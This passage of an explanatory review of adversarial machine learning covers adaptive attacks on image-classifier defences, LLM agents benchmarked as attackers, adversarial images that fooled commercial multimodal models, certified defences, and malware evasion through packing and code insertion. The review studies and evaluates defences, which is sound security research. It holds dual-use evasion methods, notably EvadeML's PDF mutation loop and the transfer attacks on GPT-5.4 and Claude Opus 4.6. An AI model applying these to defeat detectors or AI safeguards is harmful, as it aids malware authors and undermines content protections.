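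They needed no new techniques for this. The problem was how designers had tested their defences. Many had reused an attack that was adaptive against an older defence without asking what they should change for their own. Their attacks also tended to be more complicated than necessary, which makes it hard to tell why an attack has failed. A complicated defence may have only one or two parts that matter, and an attack aimed at those can be simpler and stronger.

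A deeper problem was that some attacks used the wrong objective, which is the formula an attack tries to maximise. Unless the formula is largest where the attack succeeds, even a perfect search may end at a picture that the classifier gets right. Tramèr and colleagues link this problem to five of the thirteen defences. For some detectors, they replaced the objective with a different one. They chose an ordinary picture from another class and altered the attack picture until it produced matching internal values in the network. A detector that relies on those values then has little evidence of the attack.

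Some designers also stopped their attacks after too few steps, or relied on gradients when they shouldn't have. One defence, k-winners-take-all, was meant to destroy gradients. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and a layer's values are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the layer passes on 5.0, 3.1 and 0. A tiny change to the picture could swap the last two, and the layer would pass on 5.0, 0 and 3.1. The output jumps so much that its slope is of very little use to an attacker. In such cases, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying black-box methods even when the attacker has full access to the network, since these methods compare outputs and don't need a slope.

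A weak attack also causes harm when designers use it for training. Many designers had claimed that their defence combined with adversarial training was stronger than either alone, but the combination was often weaker than adversarial training by itself. This had happened with thermometer encoding, whose designers trained the network against an attack that couldn't find most of its weaknesses. The combined version scored 80% in their tests but 30% under the stronger attack, while Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

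Some of these errors may be hard to avoid when designers attack their own work. An attacker needs only one method that breaks a defence, while its designer has to show that no such method exists. A failed attack is good news for the designer, who then has less reason to keep trying. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the tests gave no good reason to believe in the ideas behind the thirteen defences, not that those ideas are worthless. Nasr and colleagues later reported a similar pattern for chatbot defences.

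### A class that catches attacks

To make tests more reliable, many researchers adopted AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. But a defence can get around a standard test because the test is fixed. In 2024 Wang and colleagues proposed a defence with "dummy classes" that did very well against AutoAttack. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed that much of this success came from AutoAttack's objective.

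The defence adds a dummy class for each real class, so a classifier with "cat" and "dog" also has "dummy cat" and "dummy dog". During training, it learns to label altered pictures of cats "dummy cat", and it converts that label back to "cat" in its final answer. AutoAttack tries to push the score for the correct class below the highest other score. For a picture of a cat, the easiest way is usually to raise the score for "dummy cat".

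Suppose an attack has brought the scores to 3 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". By AutoAttack's objective it has succeeded, since 3 − 4 is negative. But the classifier still answers "cat". To fool it, some other class has to beat both versions of the right answer:

max(z_y, z_y+K) − max z_i < 0, where i is any class except y and y+K.

Here z is a score, y is the correct class, K is the number of real classes, and y+K is the dummy version of y. In the example the left side is 4 − 1 = 3, so the attack is still far from succeeding.

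Yu and colleagues therefore attacked both classes at once. They gave the correct class a weight of

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_y+K)))

and its dummy the remaining 1 − α, so the attack concentrates on whichever score is higher at the time. The constant c sets how sharply it switches between them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, AutoAttack had left one version of the defence 58.61% accurate after 4,900 steps. The new attack brought that down to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a longer version brought it to 29.52%. Two other versions of the defence fell from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%.

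This defence worked without destroying the gradient. An attack can follow an accurate gradient of AutoAttack's objective, and the classifier can still give the right answer. The defence did not collapse completely, as most of the 2018 defences had, but an attack designed for it removed nearly half of the accuracy that AutoAttack had measured for the first version.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could carry out these attacks. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs, receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures. It must alter the pictures, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels them. The agent breaks a defence if it cuts the classifier's accuracy by more than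 half.

The researchers searched for defences in more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 that were suitable and had public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work. They ended up with 51 versions of defences from 46 papers, and added 24 tidier versions that Google had written as exercises for students.

The agents worked in four stages: getting the classifier running, obtaining a usable gradient, trying a single step, and building a full attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code in this first round, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It often got stuck on the same obstacles that Athalye and colleagues had dealt with in 2018. In one case it replaced a step that had no slope with a made-up gradient, the sum of the picture's pixels, which didn't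 help. When a gradient existed but was useless for the attack, the agent never found the right fix. Giving a model the published paper that showed how to break the defence didn't improve its success rate much.

In the July 2025 version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Those models are now more than a year old, so current agents can probably break more.

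The 63% of research defences that survived aren't necessarily strong. In the first round, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written with an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A human attacker would solve that problem quickly. The successful attacks also need to be read with caution, since the researchers may not have set up every defence in its best form. Still, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first round. As agents improve, designers will find it harder to justify relying on nobody bothering to study a defence.

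### A defence that misreports its scores

More recently, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, returned to the idea of a misleading gradient for a narrower purpose. Their defence is against a black-box attacker who estimates the gradient from the probabilities that the classifier returns. It leaves the classifier unchanged and alters those probabilities before the attacker sees them.

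Let f be the true lead of the top answer over the runner-up, and f̃ the lead that the attacker sees. The defence chooses the returned probabilities p̃ to

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ 0.5,

where p stands for the true probabilities. The first expression becomes smaller as the two gradients point in more different directions. The condition limits the total amount by which the probabilities can change. The defence also keeps the top answer the same, so accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't suffer. Suppose a small change to a picture cuts the true lead from 0.50 to 0.46. If the returned probabilities show the lead growing to 0.53, the attacker will discard a change that was helping him.

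Javeri and colleagues allowed attackers 1,000 queries per picture. On CIFAR-10, one version of a standard attack called Square succeeded on 87.76% of pictures without the defence and 4.15% with it. The defence cut the success rate of a harder version from 99.38% to 30.71%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.12% of pictures. In the same test, the success rates against two rival defences were 36.19% and 40.53%.

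Javeri and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, and the adaptive ones have the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues described. One of the two adaptive attacks averages ten answers to cancel out randomness, but this defence isn't random, so all ten are the same. The other comes from earlier work on a different defence. Neither improved on the best ordinary attack against the same ImageNet classifier, which succeeded on 33.83% of pictures. An attack designed for this defence should be able to do at least as well.

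The defence never changes the top answer, so it does nothing to stop attacks that use only the labels, though these usually need more queries. It may also delay the attacks it targets more than it prevents them. On ten ImageNet pictures, the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the returned scores was mostly between 24.5° and 84.4°. As long as the angle is below 90°, a small enough step in the implied direction still reduces the true lead, only more slowly. Delay may be enough for a service that can limit queries, but not if attackers can open as many accounts as they like.

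An attacker can also build the pictures on another model and send the target only the finished result. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, did this with commercial AI models that interpret images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The companies keep the weights secret, which hides the gradient more thoroughly than rounding or randomness can, so Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models. In hundreds of attempts to make six commercial models misidentify people or miss explicit content, the altered pictures worked 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

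## Image classifiers whose defences survived publication

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 didn't hide their gradients, and both used adversarial training. Attacks on classifiers trained this way still fail on many pictures, even when the designers publish the weights, the code and an accurate gradient. A later method, randomised smoothing, comes with a proof that no sufficiently small change to a picture can alter the classifier's answer. Neither defence relies on a trick that an adaptive adversary could undo, so he can only search harder or make a kind of change that the designers didn't plan for.

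### Training on the attacker's best attempts

A network normally learns by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead tried to lower the loss on the worst picture that an attacker could make from each training picture. They looked for the weights θ that

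minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and L is the loss. The maximum covers every δ within the attacker's limit, and E is the average over all pictures. The attacker's problem is the maximum inside the brackets, and the designer's is the minimum outside them. If the result were close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the network, however the attacker found it.

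Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and trained the network as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Compute how the loss varies with each pixel. Move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and bring back to the limit any pixel that is now more than 8 levels from its original value.
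3. Repeat the second step until it has run seven times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
5. Go on to the next batch, and attack each picture afresh whenever it comes up again.

The network therefore always trains against an attack on its current weights. The attack also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against an attack that took a single large step, the networks learned to classify the pictures that attack produced but had no resistance to PGD.

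Even PGD might miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but their losses were all nearly equal. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They hadn't proved this, so they released their code and invited others to attack the networks.

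"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) describes a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. By late 2020, the leaderboard RobustBench listed its accuracy as 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks, a drop of less than two percentage points after three years of better attacks. Four other published defences on the same leaderboard scored below 2%.

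### How AutoAttack tests a defence

RobustBench scores its entries with AutoAttack, which was introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Croce and Hein designed it because plain PGD often made defences look better than they were. They blamed in particular PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, whose gradient can become too small to guide the attack.

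Suppose a classifier's scores are 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "bird". Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the answer for any picture. But the probability of "cat" is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, and PGD stalls. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with almost this problem, and PGD became much more effective once they scaled the scores down. They proposed a different objective for the attacker to maximise:

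−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, max z_i is the highest score of any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, this is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −0.5, and it's still −0.5 after multiplying by 1,000. It becomes positive only when the classifier gets the picture wrong.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and then continues from the best picture so far.
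- The same search with a form of the new objective, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square, a black-box attack that makes 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. A picture counts towards the defence's accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four attacks. In all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

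The defence with dummy classes got around AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein, who built it, call a minimal test and not the ultimate attack. For this reason, RobustBench restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, and its paper invites adaptive attacks so that new defences don't become too closely adapted to AutoAttack. Automated checks can help find suspicious entries. One in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected gradient masking in 11 of 12 set-ups already known to have it.

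AutoAttack seems to be accurate for networks that rely on adversarial training alone. The top entry in late 2020 scored 65.87% under its designers' own attack and 65.88% under AutoAttack.

### The record since 2020

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the RobustBench entries in July 2026 and found that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%. All the figures below are for a maximum change of 8/255.

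| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 version | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The record rose by about 9 points after 2020, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the record has not changed for about two years. The best classifier still gets about a quarter of altered pictures wrong, including the 6.4% it gets wrong even when unaltered, and an attacker who can choose among many pictures needs only one that works.

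Much of the progress came with larger networks and more training data. Mądry and colleagues had already found that network size matters. Small networks they trained against PGD gave the same answer for every picture, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered pictures. A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary because it has to keep that boundary away from the whole neighbourhood of each picture. The 2017 entry has 34 layers, each 10 times the standard width. The best entry in 2020 had 70 layers at 16 times the width, and the current best has 94 layers. In 2020, extra training data seemed to matter as much as size. Without it, a network of the same design as the top entry scored 57.14%, nearly 9 points lower.

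The latest increase came from a different kind of change, and there is some reason to be cautious about it. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a step before each activation function in a network that already scored 73.71%. When an internal value is within a set threshold of its average, the step replaces it with the average. If the average is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, everything from 1.7 to 2.3 becomes 2.0. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about ordinary pictures, but that an attacker can exploit them.

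Within that range the output is flat, so the slope is zero, as in the rounding classifier. Amini and colleagues added the step after training because it would have interfered with the training gradients. An attacker's gradients go through the same step. An adaptive attack that replaces the step with a smooth stand-in might therefore remove some of the 1.57 points gained, but the underlying network had scored 73.71% without the step.

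### What the protection costs

The record holder misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel argues that papers on robust classifiers rarely mention this loss of accuracy, because they compare new defences with older ones and not with undefended classifiers.

Part of the difference is due to the choice of network, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10. The average drop was 8.52 points on ImageNet, where the limit on changes was half as large, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Mądry and colleagues' own network also lost accuracy, reaching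 87.3% instead of the 95.2% it would have reached with ordinary training.

Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis that found it inherent and a paper arguing that a suitable definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals. In practice, the loss of accuracy has shrunk. A system that mixes the answers of a robust network and an ordinary one had the smallest loss on CIFAR-10, at 4.27 points below the best ordinary classifier.

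Training also takes longer. With seven attack steps, the designer computes about eight gradients for every one that ordinary training needs.

Making a network harder to fool may also make its training data less private. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied attackers who use a face-recognition network's weights to reconstruct what people in its training pictures look like. Several defences against this attack made the network easier to fool with altered pictures. When they reversed adversarial training, so that the network learned to rely on fragile features that people can't see, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. They suggest that robust networks may be inherently worse at protecting their training data, because the features they learn make visual sense to people.

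### A majority vote over noisy copies

Adversarial training can help a network withstand known attacks, but it doesn't prove that a better attack will fail. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for changes up to a certain size. The method takes a vote among the network's classifications of many noisy copies of an image. Earlier researchers had proposed it with weaker guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible from the votes alone.

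The classifier's owner makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs an ordinary network on all of them. The answer is the class the network picks most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Networks trained on clean pictures do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with the same kind of noise.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change smaller than

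R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

R, the certified radius, measures the ℓ2 size of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by 0.64 or spread a change of the same ℓ2 size over many values.

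Computing pA exactly would take infinitely many copies, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a cautious lower bound on its probability. If 90,000 of those 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", the bound is about 0.897, and the certified radius falls slightly, to 0.63. Such a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

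### Why the attacker can know everything

The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud around it. If an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud moves by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the network receives much the same range of noisy pictures. If it labelled 90% of the first cloud "cat", it must also label a good share of the second "cat".

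To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues asked which network would lose the most votes. Of all the networks that label 90% of the first cloud "cat", the worst is one with a straight decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and all the "dog" pictures on the side he is moving towards. For that network, the share of "cat" votes after a change δ is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of 0.5 leaves "cat" with 61% of the votes, and a change of 0.64 leaves it with 50%. Any other network with the same starting votes keeps at least as many, so a change smaller than 0.64 can't cost "cat" its majority.

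This argument holds however the attacker chooses his change, even if he knows the weights, σ, the noise distribution and the proof itself, and has unlimited computing power. No altered picture within the radius can change the result of the vote, whereas a single altered picture often defeated the earlier random defences.

The individual noise values must be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them in advance could try to fool the classifier for those particular values. But the owner draws new values for each picture, and revealing the old ones does no harm, so they meet Kerckhoffs's requirement for a key much better than a network's weights do.

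The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than R. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any such change, some network with the same starting votes would give a different answer. A particular network may still resist the change, but its owner can't tell from the votes.

### The price of a certificate

More noise allows larger certified radii, but it also hides details that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

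| Certified radius | Pictures classified correctly with this guarantee | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change a thousand pixels by 8 levels each, but an ImageNet picture has far more pixels.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds on a graphics card, so the standard set of 10,000 test pictures would take nearly two days. An ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The certified radius is also limited to about four times σ, even if the vote among all 100,000 copies is unanimous.

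An owner who wants only an answer can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture and got 65% right. The procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly, which often stops the classifier from answering but doesn't make it answer wrongly.

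Later researchers increased the radii by improving the network and the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes one method that combines smoothing with adversarial training and another that chooses σ to maximize the certified radius. The basic procedure is still in use. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a different formula for the radius but estimates it from noisy samples much as Cohen and colleagues did.

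### Changes outside the assumed set

Both defences protect against changes of a particular kind and size, and their designers publish those limits. An adaptive adversary therefore knows which changes the defences don't cover.

An attacker can evade these classifiers more often by making larger changes to the picture. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 were 46.95% accurate under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A network that gave the same answer for every picture would score 10%. No classifier can withstand changes of every size, because an attacker who can move each pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture plain grey.

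An attacker can also make a change that is small by a different measure. The standard attack on RobustBench can change all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. The radius of 0.64 in the earlier example covers such a change only up to about 3 levels per value, so it offers no guarantee against this attack. An adversarially trained network has the opposite weakness, because its training never includes a picture in which a few pixels change completely. In tests of ten models, *Auto-ART* found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between measures of change in the worst case.

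Designers can widen the set of changes they plan for. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other measures, and the 2022 overview describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of different shapes, though each version covers only the region in its own proof.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may have no reason to respect these measures. Zhang and colleagues point out that stickers on physical objects, or pictures unlike anything in the training data, often achieve the same result without subtle changes.

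## Malware packed or rewritten to avoid detectors

A malware author has less freedom than someone altering a picture, who can change any pixel and still have a picture. The malware must still run and do its harm after every change. The author can pack the whole program in a layer that hides it until it runs, or rewrite the parts that a detector checks. How well either method works depends largely on what the file must still contain afterwards.

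### Why packing defeats signatures

A signature is a pattern, often a sequence of bytes, that identifies a known piece of malware. An antivirus program compares each file with a long list of signatures. This method makes few errors on malware that closely resembles samples analysts have studied, but it misses anything new. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) notes that malware authors are therefore typically one step ahead of these programs.

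A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and attaches an unpacking routine. When someone opens the packed file, the routine restores the original program in memory and starts it. The program behaves as before, but the file's bytes are different, so the old signature no longer matches. If the packer uses encryption, each new key produces a different file. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, cite a count of more than 680,000 new files a day at VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products. Some of these files were old malware that had been repacked.

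A packed file has to unpack itself on the victim's computer, so it usually carries its own key, which therefore can't protect the program the way a cipher's secret key protects a message. An analyst can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and watch what it does. But running every file this way takes a lot of computing power, and some malware checks for a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds one. Some packers also restore only a fragment of the program at a time, so the whole program is never in memory at once. Many detectors therefore rely on static analysis, which examines a file without running it.

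Blocking every packed file would also block many harmless programs. Software companies pack their products to protect the code from copying and to compress them for faster downloads. Aghakhani and colleagues studied files that one security company collected from its customers over about three years, and found that 75% of the malicious programs and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed.

### What a detector learns from packed files

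Packing hides the program's instructions, but some of the file stays readable. Windows needs a valid header to load the file, and most packers leave the headers of icons and other resources unchanged. UPX, a popular packer, keeps one entry from each library the original program used. A learning detector can also measure the file's size and its entropy, which is how random its bytes look.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether detectors that do well on packed malware only recognise the packing, as many experts had assumed. They assembled 50,724 Windows programs, of which 4,396 were unpacked and harmless, 12,647 were packed and harmless, and 33,681 were packed and malicious. They also ran these programs through nine widely used packers and one of their own, which produced another 341,444 files, and recorded up to 56,543 features for each file, including readable strings and short byte sequences.

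"When Malware Is Packin' Heat" (2020) trained a detector on 3,956 unpacked harmless programs and the same number of packed malicious ones. The detector wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless programs, but 23.40% of the 12,647 packed harmless ones. The training set contained no packed harmless programs, so the detector learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

A detector can also learn to associate particular packers with malware. In another test, Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on harmless files packed with one group of packers and malicious files packed with another, then swapped the groups for testing. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than guessing, because the detector was classifying files almost entirely by their packers.

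The detector did much better than sceptics expected when its training was more balanced. Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested it on files from a single packer. It wrongly flagged 4% to 10% of the harmless programs and missed 3% to 9% of the malicious ones, so packing had left enough information to separate most of the files.

That information often had little to do with what the programs did. Some of the most useful byte sequences came from the headers of CAB files, a kind of compressed archive. These sequences appeared in 6,717 of the 17,043 original harmless programs but only 1,269 of the 33,681 malicious ones. Malware can contain the same bytes. When the researchers added byte sequences and strings typical of harmless software to 2,494 malicious files that a carefully trained detector had caught, 2,483 of them evaded it. This took an average of about 34 additions per file.

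*Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) found a similar reliance on surface features after training a detector on equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, all packed. The features that mattered most came from digital certificates, which the harmless files tended to have and the malicious ones lacked. But Aghakhani and colleagues note that several well-known pieces of malware, including Stuxnet, carried valid digital signatures.

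### New packers and complete encryption

A detector trained on familiar packers may fail on others. Aghakhani and colleagues left each of the nine packers out of training in turn, then tested the detector on files from that packer. It wrongly flagged 5% to 17% of the harmless files for six of the packers, and 44%, 47% and 83% for the other three. Malware authors often write their own packers, so the researchers also trained a detector on their lab-packed files and tested it on packed programs collected from real use. It missed about 42% of the malicious ones.

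*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) also found that static models could detect malware protected by off-the-shelf packers, but warned that newer packers could target such models. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) similarly says these models succeed only against packers that "are not too novel".

The researchers' own packer encrypted the entire program and gave every packed file the same unpacking routine. A detector trained only on these files was still 72.67% accurate, mainly because the malicious programs happened to be smaller. After the researchers removed size and entropy from the features and chose the remaining ones from a balanced set of files, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

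This disguise survives static analysis even if the defender has unlimited examples of it. The defender can still recognise the packer and flag every file that contains it, but whether that is acceptable depends on how many harmless programs use the same packer. A malware author is therefore safer using a packer that legitimate companies also use.

The makers of commercial detectors seem to have accepted the false positives. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues sent VirusTotal 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files from each packer, and checked the verdicts of six products that relied on machine learning and static analysis. These flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files, depending on the product and the packer, though they may have improved since. Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label their training data, so the same error can spread to new detectors.

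### Why a program is harder to change than its features

The attacks on image classifiers directly changed the numbers the classifier received. A malware detector first converts a program z into a list of features x = φ(z), such as which permissions it requests and which functions it calls. The attacker can easily calculate which features to change, but he then has to build a working program with the changed features, and such a program may not exist. For instance, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so he can't also shrink the file unless he changes something else.

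Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four limits on real changes:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically.
- The program must keep the behaviour he wants.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification.

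An earlier attack on Android detectors failed the last of these. It only added entries to the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, so a defender could undo the disguise by removing permissions the app never used.

Changing a real app also has side effects. Suppose a detector that adds up feature weights scores a malicious app 2.0 above its threshold. The attacker finds two harmless features worth −1.5 and −1.0, which should bring the app to 0.5 below the threshold. But one of them is a settings screen, which only works if he adds the code it calls, and that code needs a permission worth +0.8. The finished app is still 0.3 above the threshold.

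Pierazzi and colleagues write the score of the finished program as

f(x + δ + η),

where δ is the change the attacker planned and η is the side effects. He usually can't calculate η in advance, because it depends on how the new code fits into that particular program.

They also prove that an attack can succeed only if some permitted change to the features fools the detector, and that it is certain to succeed if the attacker can also turn every permitted change into a working object. He can generally do this with images, because he can set each pixel independently, but usually not with software, where he has to search among working programs.

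These limits slow an attacker down but don't necessarily stop him. Pierazzi and colleagues took working pieces of code from harmless Android apps and added them to malicious ones, without removing any of the malicious code. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. In experiments with about 170,000 apps, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a version of it that spread its weights over more features. Making an evasive app took a few minutes on average. The added code worked much like good words in spam, but was harder to fit in.

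### Searching for a PDF that still works

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, built a system called EvadeML that altered malicious PDFs largely at random and kept the most promising results. It saw only the detector's scores. The search worked in rounds:

1. Make a population of 48 altered copies of a malicious PDF by deleting, inserting or replacing some of its parts. The new parts come from harmless PDFs.
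2. Open each copy in a sandbox and check that it still makes the same network requests as the original. Discard those that don't.
3. Score the working copies with the detector, and stop if one passes as harmless.
4. Otherwise, keep the best copies, alter them again, and continue for up to 20 rounds.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 500 malicious PDFs and two detectors. PDFrate used properties such as the number of pages and the length of objects. The other detector, an early version of Hidost, checked for 6,087 structural paths, each describing where an object sits in the document. It had withstood its designers' own attack in 2013.

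EvadeML reportedly succeeded on all 500 files against both detectors. The search against PDFrate took about a week on one desktop computer. Many of the disguises were simple. Inserting a page from a harmless document was enough for 155 files, because a new page changed the file size, the number of fonts and many other features at once. In one case, adding a few pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, below its usual threshold of 0.5, without changing the malicious part of the file.

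EvadeML's result against Hidost was somewhat overstated. Tong, Li and colleagues found a bug in how EvadeML extracted features (*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, 2017). With the bug fixed, the attack succeeded against Hidost for 84% of their 100 test files. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) later reported evading PDFrate and Hidost every time without using the detectors' scores.

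Xu and colleagues assumed that the detectors' owners would not respond to the altered files. Their experiment shows that the detectors relied on features malware doesn't need, but a fixed set of disguises might still fail after the owners retrain the detectors.

### Features that malware has to keep

Tong and colleagues tested such a response by running EvadeML on 40 malicious PDFs, adding the successful disguises to the training data, retraining the detector, and repeating the process. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the 40. The retrained detector also resisted it on 96 of the 100 test files, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

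Running real PDFs through a sandbox is slow, so designers often simulate the attack by changing the list of features directly. This worked less well than using real PDFs because a simulated attacker can delete the feature that represents the malicious script. The detector then learns to flag a list of features that belongs to a harmless document.

Tong and colleagues therefore looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. A PDF that attacks through a script, for example, needs somewhere to store the script and usually something to start it. They identified eight conserved features among the roughly 6,000 in the early version of Hidost, and seven among the 961 in the revised version.

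They then repeated the simulated attack, this time letting the attacker change everything except the conserved features. He looked for the features x that

minimise f(x) + λ·c(x_M, x), subject to xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

Here x_M is the original malicious file's features, f is the detector's score, c is the amount of change, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping changes small. The table gives the share of test files on which each detector resisted EvadeML.

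| Training | Early Hidost | Revised Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| On EvadeML's disguises | 96% | 98% |
| On simulated changes to any feature | 62% | 70% |
| On simulated changes that kept conserved features | 87% | 100% |

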